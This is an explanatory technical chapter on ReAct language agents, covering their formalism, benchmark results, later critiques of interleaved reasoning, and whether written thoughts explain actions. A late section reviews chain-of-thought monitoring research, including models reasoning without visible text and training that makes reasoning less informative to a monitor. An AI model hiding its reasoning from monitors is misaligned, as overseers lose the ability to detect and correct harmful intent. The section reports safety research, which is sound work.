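At step t, an agent has a context, which is everything that has happened so far:

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Its policy π(aₜ | cₜ) gives the probability of each possible next action. This is hard to get right when the best action follows from the context only through several steps of inference. ReAct therefore enlarges the set of actions from A to

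Â = A ∪ L,

where L is the set of all possible pieces of language. An action from L is a *thought*. It has no effect on the environment and brings back no observation. It only makes the context longer:

cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ)

A thought adds no outside information, since everything in it comes from the context or the model's training. It can still help because a written conclusion becomes part of the model's input, so the model doesn't have to work it out again at every later step.

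The language space L is unlimited, so an agent that started from nothing could never learn which thoughts are worth writing. Yao and colleagues used few-shot prompting with a model already trained on a great deal of human reasoning. To make the examples, people solved a few tasks and typed what they were thinking above each action. In the game and in WebShop, the model marks a thought with the word "think", and the scaffold returns "OK."

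### One trajectory from start to finish

For factual questions, the agent had three actions:

- search[name] returns the first five sentences of the Wikipedia article with that name. If there is no such article, it returns up to five similar names.
- lookup[text] returns the next sentence on the page that contains the text, like Ctrl+F in a browser.
- finish[answer] gives the answer and ends the episode.

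Yao and colleagues deliberately chose retrieval tools much weaker than others available in 2022, so that the model would have to reason about what to look for.

One example in the ReAct paper is a question about the Colorado orogeny, an ancient episode of mountain building. The task is to find the elevation of the area that the orogeny's eastern sector extends into.

| Step | Thought (paraphrased) | Action | Observation (shortened) |
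|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the area the eastern sector extends into, then that area's elevation | search[Colorado orogeny] | An episode of mountain building in and around Colorado |
| 2 | There is nothing here about the eastern sector, so look it up | lookup[eastern sector] | It extends into the High Plains |
| 3 | Now find the elevation of the High Plains | search[High Plains] | The name refers to two different regions |
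| 4 | The one in the United States is needed | search[High Plains (United States)] | The land rises from about 1,800 to 7,000 feet |
| 5 | That is the answer | finish[1,800 to 7,000 ft] | |

The first thought states a plan, the second records that something is missing, and the fourth resolves an ambiguity. Without the thoughts, the five actions would be the same, but a model given the example would have to infer why each action follows from the last.

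A person wrote this trajectory, and PaLM-540B received it with five others before each question. The model's own trajectories look similar. One question describes an admiral only as a co-author of the writer David Chanoff and asks which president appointed him ambassador to Britain. The model searched for Chanoff, then for Admiral William J. Crowe, and correctly answered Bill Clinton.

### Dense and sparse thoughts

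In the question-answering tests, the model writes a thought before every action, which Yao and colleagues call dense reasoning. A household task can take more than 50 actions, most of them routine, so for these tasks they wrote examples with sparse thoughts and let the model decide when to write one.

In one such example, the task is to put a clean lettuce on the dining table. The first thought breaks the task into finding the lettuce, washing it and putting it down. The second lists the places where a lettuce is likely to be. Three actions follow with no written thoughts between them (go to the fridge, open it, go to the dining table), and the next thought comes only when the lettuce turns up.

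The dense form of ReAct, with a thought before each action, is now the standard version. The language-agents lecture in Princeton's spring 2026 natural language processing course presents this form, in which an action may be a call to any software tool.

### The two question sets

Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, collected 112,779 questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia article. They showed crowd workers the opening paragraphs of two articles and asked them to write a question that required both. Some questions leave out a fact that the reader must find first. To find the birthday of Radiohead's singer, for example, one must first work out that he is Thom Yorke. Other questions ask for a comparison, such as whether Iron Maiden and AC/DC come from the same country. The researchers' own system could not confidently answer any of the 7,405 questions in the development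 set. HotpotQA is still in use, and *KGCaRe* (2026), for example, describes tests on 500 of its questions.

FEVER, by Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), is a set of claims to check against Wikipedia. *CFEVER* (2024), which describes a Chinese counterpart, reports that annotators made FEVER's 185,445 claims by rewriting sentences from the introductions of about 50,000 popular pages. Other annotators then labelled each claim as supported, refuted or impossible to decide from Wikipedia. The development set has 6,666 claims with each label (*A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification*, 2020), so an agent that always gave the same answer would score 33%. About 87% of the claims need only one page, which makes FEVER a much simpler search problem than HotpotQA.

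Both datasets come with the relevant passages, but Yao and colleagues withheld them. The model had to remember the facts or find them.

### ReAct against chain of thought

Yao and colleagues made the comparison prompts by deleting parts of the ReAct examples. Removing the thoughts left an action-only prompt ("Act"), removing the actions and observations left a chain-of-thought prompt, and removing all three left a standard prompt with only questions and answers. They also tested *self-consistency*, which takes the most common answer from 21 chains of thought that the model writes separately, with some randomness.

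| Prompt for PaLM-540B | HotpotQA, exact match | FEVER, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain of thought | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Chain of thought with self-consistency | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Act | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| Self-consistency first, then ReAct | 34.2 | 64.6 |
| ReAct first, then self-consistency | 35.1 | 62.0 |

Access to Wikipedia helped on FEVER. One claim is that *Reign Over Me* is an American film made in 2010. With ReAct, the model found the date 2007 and rejected the claim. With chain of thought, it wrote out the question of whether the film was made in 2010 and answered "Yes, it was." The action-only agent ran the same search as ReAct but still got the answer wrong.

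On HotpotQA, ReAct did worse than chain of thought and worse than answering directly with no reasoning or search, but the differences are small. In a separate run on 500 random HotpotQA questions, PaLM-540B scored 29.4 with ReAct, two points above its figure in the table. ReAct trails chain of thought by the same two points. It leads Act by no more than that (1.7 points on HotpotQA and 2.0 on FEVER), though it leads on both.

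The best results came from combining the model's memory with search. In one combination, the agent starts with ReAct and falls back on self-consistency if it has no answer after seven steps on HotpotQA or five on FEVER. In the other, it starts with self-consistency and switches to ReAct if the most common answer gets fewer than half the votes, which suggests that the model's memory is unreliable on that question. Either combination needed only three to five chains of thought to match self-consistency alone with 21.

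People sometimes quote the combined scores as ReAct's own. The Princeton lecture from 2026, for example, lists 35.1 and 64.6 in the row for ReAct. ReAct alone scored 27.4 and 60.9.

All of these scores were far below those of specialised systems. Yao and Cao (2022) report on Google's research blog that a system trained on about 140,000 examples scored 67.5 on HotpotQA, and one trained on about 90,000 scored 89.5 on FEVER. The ReAct prompts contained six examples for HotpotQA and three for FEVER.

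### Different mistakes

To find out how the methods differed on HotpotQA, Yao and colleagues sampled about 50 correct and 50 incorrect trajectories from each and labelled them by hand.

| | ReAct | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| **Among correct answers** | | |
| Sound reasoning and facts | 94% | 86% |
| Made-up reasoning or facts | 6% | 14% |
| **Among wrong answers** | | |
| Reasoning error | 47% | 16% |
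| Search found nothing useful | 23% | – |
| Made-up reasoning or facts | 0% | 56% |
| Right answer, but not worded like the label | 29% | 28% |

Chain of thought failed mainly because the model invented facts. In one case, it gave 1916 as the year a scientific journal from the Bronx first appeared, but the correct answer was 1909. With ReAct, the model had a page to read from, and none of the labelled failures came from invented facts.

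Reasoning errors became more common with ReAct. Often the model got into a loop, repeating the same thought and action until it ran out of steps. Yao and colleagues suspected this was partly because the model always chose the most probable next word, which makes it hard to leave a loop. They also thought the fixed order of thought, action and observation gave the model less freedom to reason than a plain chain of thought. Useless search results also tended to disrupt the model's reasoning.

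The 0% applies only to failures, and 6% of ReAct's correct answers still relied on made-up information. In one example, the model had to say which board game came out first, San Marco or About Time. It found a district of Venice called San Marco and no page for About Time. It then wrote that About Time was a film from 2013 and concluded that San Marco must have come first, which happened to match the label.

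If only answers with sound reasoning count, these percentages lower ReAct's HotpotQA score from 27.4 to about 25.8 and chain of thought's from 29.4 to about 25.3, so the two are level. If right answers worded differently from the label count too (one ReAct answer was "Israeli" where the label had "Israel-American"), both scores rise to nearly 50. These are rough estimates because the samples are small.

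Some labels were also out of date. One question was about the size of a hotel that had grown since the dataset appeared. Of the four prompts, only ReAct led the model to the current figure, which differed from the label.

### Training smaller models on ReAct trajectories

ReAct prompting worked badly with smaller models. With the 8-billion and 62-billion-parameter versions of PaLM, it was the worst of the four basic prompts on HotpotQA, apparently because a few examples weren't enough to teach those models both reasoning and acting.

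Fine-tuning reversed the order, making ReAct the best method at both sizes. Yao and colleagues collected 3,000 trajectories in which the largest model had reached the right answer with ReAct, and trained the smaller models to reproduce the thoughts, actions and observations in full. They did the same for the other three methods. After fine-tuning on ReAct, the 8-billion-parameter model did better than the 62-billion-parameter model did with any of the four prompts, and the 62-billion-parameter model did better than the 540-billion-parameter model did with any of them.

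Models trained on plain answers or chains of thought improved much less and soon began to get worse. Yao and colleagues explain that training on three thousand answers teaches a model facts, some of them false, that are little use for other questions, whereas training on as many searches teaches it how to look things up.

### ALFWorld: a household in text

Question answering takes only a handful of steps. For longer tasks, Yao and colleagues used ALFWorld, a text game by Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020), including Hausknecht from the text-game papers. ALFWorld is a text version of ALFRED, a set of tasks in a simulated 3D house. The player types commands such as "go to fridge 1" and "take knife 1 from countertop 2". If a command fails, the game displays "Nothing happens."

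The six types of task are putting an object somewhere, putting two objects somewhere, examining an object under a lamp, and cleaning, heating or cooling an object before putting it away. The usual test has 134 games set in rooms that don't appear in the 3,553 training games, which meets one of the demands that came out of the hash experiment.

The trained agent used for comparison was BUTLER, from the ALFWorld paper. It learned by imitation over 100,000 episodes, playing the games while a hand-written rule-based program supplied the correct action for each situation it reached. Shridhar and colleagues had tried reinforcement learning first, but an untrained agent that writes commands word by word almost never produces one the game accepts.

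For ReAct, people annotated three example games for each type of task. Each prompt contained two of the three, in either order, and Yao and colleagues tested all six possible prompts for each type.

| Success rate, % | Put | Clean | Heat | Cool | Examine | Put two | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, best of 6 | 92 | 58 | 96 | 86 | 78 | 41 | 71 |
| ReAct, average | 65 | 39 | 83 | 76 | 55 | 24 | 57 |
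| Act, best of 6 | 88 | 42 | 74 | 67 | 72 | 41 | 45 |
| BUTLER, best of 8 | 46 | 39 | 74 | 100 | 22 | 24 | 37 |

The best ReAct prompts succeeded in 71% of the games, compared with 45% for the best action-only prompts and 37% for BUTLER. ReAct beat action-only prompting in all six paired trials, with relative gains of 33% to 90%.

One game shows what the thoughts contributed. The task was to put a clean knife on a countertop. The action-only agent picked up a knife, then tried to wash it without first going to the sink, which had no effect. It kept moving between the three countertops, trying to pick up knives and wash the one it already had, and never escaped this loop. The ReAct agent took the knife, wrote that it now had to go to the sink and clean it, and then did so.

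### How large was the lead?

The 71% is the score of the best of six prompts, as measured on the test games. A user who picked one of the six without knowing their scores should expect the average, 57%. The worst ReAct prompts reached 48%, above the best action-only result.

The scores for separate task types make the comparison with Act less clear. Most of Act's scores by type are well above its overall 45%, which is only possible if the best results for different types came from different prompts. Choosing the best prompt for each type and weighting by the number of games would give about 76% for ReAct and 64% for Act, a gap of 12 points instead of 26. Choosing the best prompts from so few games exaggerates both figures, but they still show how much the results depended on which two examples the prompt contained.

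The 37% for BUTLER comes from a single agent that Shridhar and colleagues trained on all six types of task at once. The other BUTLER figures in the table come from six specialised agents, one per type, which together would succeed in about 52% of the games. That is the closer comparison, because ReAct also had separate prompts for each type. ReAct's average beats it by about five points, or seven or eight games out of 134, and its best result by 19 points. However, BUTLER had the advantage of being able to try alternative wordings when a command failed. Without this, the agent trained on all six types managed only 22%.

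Still, two examples per task type did at least as well as 100,000 episodes of training. The method also wasn't specific to PaLM, since a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 reached 78% with the prompts that had worked best for PaLM.

Yao and colleagues also tried correcting an agent in the middle of a game. In one failed attempt, one of the model's thoughts included a false sentence. After a person deleted that sentence and added a few hints to a later thought, the agent completed the task. Completing it by hand would have meant typing dozens of commands. This was a single demonstration, but an action-only agent has no written thoughts to edit.

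### WebShop

On WebShop's 500 test instructions, PaLM-540B got one worked example, with or without thoughts.

| | Task score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 62.3 | 30.1% |
| ReAct | 66.6 | 40.0% |
| Imitation learning | 59.9 | 29.1% |
| Imitation plus reinforcement learning | 62.4 | 28.7% |
| Human experts | 82.1 | 59.6% |

Without written thoughts, the large model (Act) matched the agents that had trained in the shop. Adding thoughts gained it about ten points, or some 50 purchases, which is too many to attribute to chance. The thoughts mostly helped with choosing, the step at which the trained agents had failed. They let the model connect the customer's words with a seller's differently worded options. Human experts still did much better than the model, and they looked at more products and reworded their searches more often.

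In one test, the customer wanted a sixteen-pack of apple cinnamon freeze-dried banana chips for under 50 dollars. The action-only agent opened the first result, strawberry-banana crisps for 85 dollars, and bought them, earning a reward of 0.125. The ReAct agent first wrote down what was wrong with each of the top three products. It then opened the most promising one, chose apple cinnamon and a pack of 16, and earned the full reward.

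Just before those correct clicks, the agent had wrongly named the pack of 6 in its thought, so a thought is not always a reliable account of what the agent does next. Later researchers tested how much the content of the thoughts matters, and the next section describes their results.

### What was new

Several groups had connected language models to browsers and robots before ReAct. WebGPT, by Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI, was a version of GPT-3 that answered questions using a text-only browser. It could search, follow links, scroll and save quotations. Any other output counted as an invalid action, so the model could not write down a plan. It started each step with a fresh context, and its only memory of earlier steps was a summary that the scaffold supplied.

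WebGPT was expensive to build because people had to record about 6,000 browsing sessions for it to imitate and compare about 21,500 pairs of answers. Judges preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. WebGPT wrote paragraph-length answers to open questions, so its scores can't be compared with ReAct's. Its method was closest to the action-only prompt, except that WebGPT was trained instead of being shown examples.

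SayCan, by Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, controlled a robot in an office kitchen. The robot had a fixed list of skills, such as "pick up the sponge". For each skill π with description ℓ, a language model estimated how likely it was to be a useful next step for the instruction i. A second network, trained by reinforcement learning, estimated how likely the skill was to succeed in the current state s. The robot carried out the skill with the highest product:

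p(succeeds | s, ℓ) × p(ℓ | i)

If someone asked for an apple and there was none in view, the language model would give "pick up the apple" a high value and the second network would give it a low one. Of 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a correct plan for 84% and carried out 74%. But the language model's input listed only the steps so far, not whether they had worked.

SayCan had a variant with written reasoning. When asked for a fruit-flavoured drink without caffeine, the model first wrote an explanation concluding that lime soda would do, then chose the steps. It wrote this explanation once, before the plan began, and could not revise it in response to what happened.

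Inner Monologue came closest to ReAct. After each action, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2022) told the language model in words whether the action had succeeded, which objects were in view or what a person had answered. SayCan completed 30.8% of the tasks in tests in its kitchen, some with deliberate interference. Reports of success and failure raised this to 48.7%, and adding descriptions of the objects raised it to 60.4%.

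Most of this "monologue" was feedback from outside. Yao and colleagues argued that it didn't really consist of inner thoughts, since the model mainly restated the scene and what remained to be done. That is broadly fair, although one tabletop version used chain of thought and had the robot write down its goal state as it worked. The ReAct paper is a little inconsistent about which system came first. It presents ReAct as the first system to combine reasoning and action in a closed loop with an environment, but elsewhere credits Inner Monologue with the first such loop.

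To measure the difference, Yao and colleagues wrote a version of the ALFWorld prompts called ReAct-IM. Its thoughts were limited to breaking down the current goal and naming the current subgoal. They left out whether a subgoal was complete, what to do next and where an object might be. ReAct-IM succeeded in 53% of the games with its best prompts and 48% on average, compared with 71% and 57% for ReAct. It did worse than ReAct on five of the six task types and better on cleaning.

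In the game with the knife, the ReAct-IM agent wrote that it needed "to find a clean knife". It picked up a dirty one, put it on the counter as if it were clean, and then repeatedly tried to put down the same knife.

The comparison supports the idea that planning and common-sense guesses help more than restating the goal. But the ReAct-IM prompts also repeated a thought after almost every action, while the ReAct prompts used thoughts sparingly, so either difference could explain the gap. ReAct-IM only imitated Inner Monologue's style in a text game, so the comparison did not test the robot system itself.

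ReAct gave the model more freedom in what it could write and when. A thought could be a plan, a doubt or a guess, and it could respond to the latest observation. The same method worked for four quite different tasks without any training. Yao and colleagues also ran each task with and without the thoughts, which made it possible to estimate what the thoughts contributed.

### Limits and dangers named at the time

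Yao and colleagues thought prompting would soon reach its limits. A complicated task with many possible actions needs more worked examples, which may not fit into the model's input. They expected better results from fine-tuning on more human-written trajectories and from combining ReAct with reinforcement learning. They had so far fine-tuned only on HotpotQA.

Yao and colleagues also warned briefly that a model that can act on the web or in the physical world might look up private or inappropriate information, or do harm directly. They avoided this in their own experiments by restricting the agents to Wikipedia and WebShop, where the agents could not edit articles or spend real money. They advised other researchers to consider these risks before attempting anything more extensive.

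## What later tests found about why ReAct works

Yao and colleagues claimed that reasoning helps a ReAct agent because it comes between actions, where it can respond to the latest observation and guide the next step. They also claimed that people can read the thoughts to see why the agent acts as it does. These claims need separate tests, since a thought can improve an agent's choices without fully explaining them.

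### Moving or emptying the thoughts

In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) tested whether the position of the thoughts matters. They went back to ALFWorld, the household text game, with the original ReAct code and changed only the worked examples in the prompt.

In one of the original examples, the agent has to put a spray bottle on the toilet. When it finds the bottle, it writes that it has found it and must now take it. Verma and colleagues combined all such thoughts into one, placed before the first action. Since the agent has not yet found the bottle at that point, they changed "now I find" to "once I find". A model that imitates this example writes its whole plan first and then acts. In a second version, they also replaced the names of things and places with phrases such as "the object" and "the desired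 location".

Other changes tested the content of the thoughts. In the placebo version, every thought became a stock phrase about taking a deep breath and working step by step. Another version reversed the order of the statements within each thought. Two more versions added failed commands to the examples, one with a thought explaining the failure and one without.

| Success rate, % | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
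|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ReAct prompt | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| All thoughts at the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50.0 |
| The same, without specific names | 41.0 | 50.7 | 33.3 | 46.6 |
| Placebo phrases | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| Reversed order | 28.3 | 42.5 | 30.0 | 50.0 |
| Failed commands added | 43.3 | 47.0 | 50.0 | 53.3 |
| Failed commands with explanations | 41.6 | 44.7 | 36.6 | 30.0 |

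The three OpenAI models scored 17 to 20 points higher when all the thoughts came at the start. Claude 3 Opus did best with the original prompt, but it succeeded in only four more of the 60 games than with the rearranged prompt, a difference that could be chance. So putting thoughts between the actions did not help three of the models and may have helped the fourth a little.

Verma and colleagues also concluded that the content of the thoughts makes little difference. This fits the results for the OpenAI models, which did about as well or better with placebo phrases. But Claude, the only model to win more than half its games with the original prompt, fell from 34 wins to 18, too large a drop to put down to chance.

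The weaker models may have had little benefit to lose, because thoughts can't help much if the model fails to turn them into valid commands. The game rejected 40% of the commands that GPT-3.5-Instruct gave after writing a thought, and 80% of those from GPT-3.5-Turbo. This doesn't fully explain the results, though, because Claude's performance dropped just as far when the examples included explanations of failed commands, which are real information.

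### Examples from another task

The original ReAct prompts always included two examples of heating something before the agent was asked to heat an apple. Verma and colleagues kept the thoughts in their usual places but made the examples less similar to the task.

| Success rate, % | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ReAct prompt | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
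| Synonyms for objects and places | 1.6 | 47.6 | 13.3 | 50.0 |
| Different goal location, pointless repeated steps | 30.0 | 42.5 | 23.3 | 46.6 |
| Examples that take the shortest route | 20.1 | 39.5 | 50.0 | 43.3 |
| Six examples, one of each task type | 32.0 | too long | 23.3 | 50.0 |
| One matching example, one from another type | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 60.0 |
| Both examples from another type | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 6.6 |

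When both examples came from another type of task, every model almost always failed. Putting the thoughts at the start didn't prevent this, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's score with that arrangement fell from 46.6% to 10.4%. Verma and colleagues concluded that the models were adapting the nearest example rather than reasoning about the household.

Part of the collapse may have a less damaging explanation. The prompt has no list of commands, so the model has to learn their wording from the examples. If both examples are about putting things on shelves, it never sees how to word a command to heat something. But two further tests with GPT-3.5-Instruct, in which the examples included every command the task required, suggest that missing commands were not the whole problem. Given examples of putting one object somewhere and asked to do the same with two objects, the model succeeded 9% of the time, down from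 52%. Given examples of heating an object and putting it away, and asked only to put one away, its success rate fell from 18% to zero.

A prompt with one example of each task type mostly restored the original scores, so a user who knows all the task types in advance can avoid the collapse, though this makes the prompt longer. It doesn't help with task types the user didn't foresee. Yao and colleagues had called ReAct robust to the choice of prompt, but they had only swapped examples for others of the same task type.

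### How much the 2024 figures can show

The agents in this experiment performed surprisingly poorly. In 2022, PaLM had averaged 57% on the full set of 134 games. Two years later, GPT-4 won 23% of a smaller sample and did worse than both versions of GPT-3.5. GPT-4's score more than doubled when the examples included a few failed commands, which suggests that planning was not its main weakness.

The command format was probably part of the trouble. Claude 3 Haiku, a smaller model, never produced a command the game could parse, even after the researchers added instructions on how to write one, though the same instructions helped the larger Claude models. When an agent starts out this badly, a new prompt may help by fixing how the model uses the game, and we then learn little from the improvement about why a working ReAct agent succeeds.

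To save money, Verma and colleagues tested GPT-4 and Claude on only 60 games, ten of each type. GPT-4's 20-point gain from early thoughts amounts to 12 games and is unlikely to be chance, but many of the smaller differences in the GPT-4 and Claude results could be. The GPT-3.5 models nominally played all 134 games, and the baseline of 27.6% matches 37 wins out of 134. But no whole number of wins out of 134 gives 46.6%, whereas 28 out of 60 does if the last digit is cut off, as it is elsewhere in the table. Unless 46.6% is an average over task types, the best-known comparison in the study may therefore involve two different sets of games.

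The experiment also didn't include an agent that wrote no thoughts. It compared different ways of writing thoughts, so it couldn't establish whether writing them helped.

The team's revised version, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), came out the following year. It added WebShop and more models, including GPT-4o and the small open model Llama 3.1-8B, and reached the same conclusions. The team also said that moving the thoughts to the start requires an environment that doesn't change by itself. In a kitchen, for example, a plan made at the start still works ten steps later if nobody else moves the objects.

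### Agents with no thoughts at all

Kim, Rhee and colleagues (2025) made the missing comparison in *ReflAct*, running four models on the 134 ALFWorld games under three conditions: no thoughts, a ReAct thought before each action, and a plan written only at the first step. Each prompt had one worked example. They also tested their own method, ReflAct, in which the thought describes the agent's situation in relation to its goal instead of working out the next action.

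| ALFWorld success rate, % | No thoughts | ReAct | Plan at the start | ReflAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.1 | 85.1 | 85.8 | 93.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.3 | 53.0 | 59.0 | 66.4 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 53.7 | 81.3 | 81.3 | 83.6 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 21.6 | 29.1 | 30.6 | 60.5 |

All four models did better with thoughts than without. GPT-4o gained nine points from ReAct and Llama 3.1-70B gained almost 28. But a plan at the start worked at least as well as ReAct for every model, though for GPT-4o the two differed by only one game. This supports part of the 2024 result. In ALFWorld, an agent benefits from written reasoning but doesn't need it between actions. However, the large loss from interleaving that Verma and colleagues had found did not reappear.

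In less predictable games, ReAct sometimes did better than planning at the start. On ScienceWorld, a text game about school science experiments, Llama 3.1-8B succeeded 27.5% of the time with ReAct and 14.7% with an initial plan. On the Jericho text games, GPT-4o's average reward was 50.4 with ReAct and 45.6 with a plan, although GPT-4o-mini did better with the plan. These results are too mixed to show in general when interleaving reasoning and actions helps.

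The thoughts also caused some failures. In one game, the agent had to find a bar of soap. It took a soap bottle from a cabinet, put it back, and then wrote that it should look for the soap in that same cabinet. It got stuck in a loop and lost. Both GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-8B lost some games with ReAct that they won without thoughts, though the reverse happened more often.

ReflAct was an attempt to prevent this. After finding a spray bottle, a ReAct agent writes that it must take the bottle next. A ReflAct agent writes that it is at cabinet 2, has found the bottle, and is now closer to its goal of putting the bottle on the toilet. Such thoughts resemble those in the imitation of Inner Monologue that did worse than ReAct in 2022, but the prompts for that imitation left out whether a subgoal was complete. ReflAct and ReAct agents both write a thought at every step but differ in its content, so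 ReflAct's higher scores are evidence that content matters after all. The smallest model gained the most, doubling its success rate.

### Switching reasoning on and off in newer models

Both debates concern models that learn a task from examples in the prompt. Developers now train models to reason at length and use tools, and an agent usually starts with instructions and tool descriptions rather than examples. The 2024 collapse doesn't directly apply to agents without examples, because they have no wrong example to copy. It is still unclear whether thoughts between actions help, and several experiments from 2026 are relevant to that question.

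*Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) comes closest to the original action-only test. It describes a team of agents that solve grid puzzles by working out the rule behind a few examples. One agent has a "think" tool, a private scratchpad for notes. With two guesses allowed per puzzle, removing the tool lowered the success rate from 57.5% to 51.75%, a drop too large to be chance, and cut the cost by 32%. Without the tool, the system still did far better than a single call to the model with chain of thought, which solved 30%. Most of the gain over that single call came from dividing up the work and checking solutions by running code. The tool may have helped because it provided a separate scratchpad or simply because the agent wrote more text, and the test doesn't show which.

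Two other papers tested whether an agent needs its earlier thoughts, all of which ReAct keeps in the context. The Chinese company MiniMax built its M2 models around the same loop. The models alternate between reasoning and tool calls, and receive all their earlier reasoning each time. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that keeping the earlier reasoning improved results across agent benchmarks, especially in long searches and software engineering.

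*When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) found the opposite on 80 office, coding, security and web tasks. Deleting all past reasoning raised the average score from 62.67 to 71.78 and reduced the amount of text the model had to process by more than 60%. Nearly two-thirds of the gain came from one group of 20 tasks, so the average could easily differ on another set. Deleting random parts of the reasoning also changed the results. The paper describes how a small deletion can lead an agent to choose a different tool, which returns a different observation and eventually changes the whole trajectory.

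The two results don't necessarily conflict. MiniMax designed its models to work with their earlier reasoning, so removing it gives them input they weren't designed for. An agent that loses its old thoughts can still write a new one before it acts, and the old ones may be mostly redundant when the observations remain in its context.

Many newer models also have a thinking mode that users can turn on or off. *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026) tested agents that see and move in simulated surroundings. With thinking on, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 did better at perception and planning, but worse at tasks that required precise movement, such as navigation and alignment. *AJ-Bench* (2026) tested agents that use tools to judge other agents' work. In all three areas tested, DeepSeek-V3.2 was a worse judge with thinking on. GPT-5-mini generally improved when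 its reasoning effort went from low to medium, but not consistently from medium to high.

So the benefit depends on the model and the task, as it did in 2022, when written thoughts helped far more on WebShop than on HotpotQA. Turning off a thinking mode is a less precise test than changing where the thoughts appear, because it removes reasoning before the first action as well as between later ones.

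### Does a thought explain the action that follows?

The ReAct paper argued that readers could inspect the thoughts to understand "the decision basis of model actions", and that they could tell which information came from the model's memory and which from the environment. The second claim holds up well because the scaffold records observations separately, so anyone can compare a thought with what the agent had seen. For example, a reader can spot the mistake when an agent picks up a dirty knife and then writes about a clean one.

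To support their claim about control, Yao and colleagues relied on their one demonstration in ALFWorld, in which a person edited the agent's thoughts. They suggested that such edits could change a model's "internal belief" as well as its goal. But the edits included hints, so the person was also helping the agent with the task. Yao and colleagues left a systematic study for later.

Kim and colleagues examined how thoughts change the probabilities a model gives to possible next actions. In one game, an agent had to heat an apple and put it in the garbage can, and it had just opened the microwave. Without a thought, Llama 3.1-8B gave a high probability to heating the apple and some probability to putting it down or going elsewhere. A sensible thought concentrated the probability on suitable actions. When the researchers inserted a wrong thought, the probability moved towards unsuitable ones.

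They also measured how undecided the model was across all 134 games, using the entropy of its choice of action:

H = −Σ π(a | c) log π(a | c)

Here π(a | c) is the probability of action a in context c, and H is zero when the model is certain. H averaged 1.23 without thoughts and 0.30 with ReAct. With natural logarithms, these values are equivalent to choosing among about 3.4 and 1.35 equally likely actions, respectively.

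So thoughts influence what the agent does next, and editing one can redirect it, but they don't necessarily explain its decisions. A ReAct thought often names the next action, as in "Next, I need to take it", and the model then carries it out. The model has made much of the decision by the time it finishes the thought, and the reader still doesn't know why it wrote that thought instead of another.

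GPT-4o won 76% of the ALFWorld games without writing any thoughts, so it didn't need written reasoning for most of them. When a model can choose the right action with or without a written thought, the thought may be part of how it chose or may only accompany the choice, and we can't tell which from the text.

### Written reasoning as a safety check

This question became more important once developers wanted to use written reasoning to catch misbehaviour. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a second model or a person reads an agent's reasoning for signs that it intends harm. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called the method promising but imperfect and warned that it might be fragile. It asked developers to consider how their training and design decisions would affect it.

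A monitor is more useful if the model has to write out its reasoning to solve a hard problem and can't easily control what that reasoning reveals. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced a test of this control and found that leading reasoning models had little of it.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reported in September that safety researchers believed OpenAI's new model did less of its reasoning in visible text. In November, OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the 2025 warning, helped to lead the work. The paper examined how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control the reasoning they do write. Better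 pretraining and some changes in architecture made models better at solving problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase their control over what they wrote. The researchers called their measures of both abilities imperfect but expected more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before their release, came to a similar view in December. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

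These reports concern models that developers trained to reason, whereas PaLM in 2022 imitated a few thoughts that people had written into its prompt, so they don't show that ReAct's original thoughts were misleading. But they are evidence against treating readable thoughts as a lasting advantage of the design, because a newer model in the same loop may leave more of its reasoning unwritten.

The decline may be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its own output. They measure this with mutual information, which is how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. The method needs no labels and no monitor, so it doesn't teach the model to satisfy a particular monitor. They tested it on three models whose reasoning they had deliberately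 made less informative, for example by compressing it or by training the model against a monitor, and monitoring improved in every case. The method also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning hadn't been altered in this way. Being able to predict an action from a thought gives a useful warning even if the thought didn't cause the action.

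## Reflexion: retrying a task with written notes on past failures

A ReAct agent's thoughts last only until the end of the attempt. If the agent fails a task and starts again, its context is empty and it may well make the same mistake. Reinforcement learning can correct this by changing the model's weights, but that takes many attempts and a lot of computation. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) tried a less demanding method in *Reflexion*, in which the model writes a short note about what went wrong and reads it before trying again.

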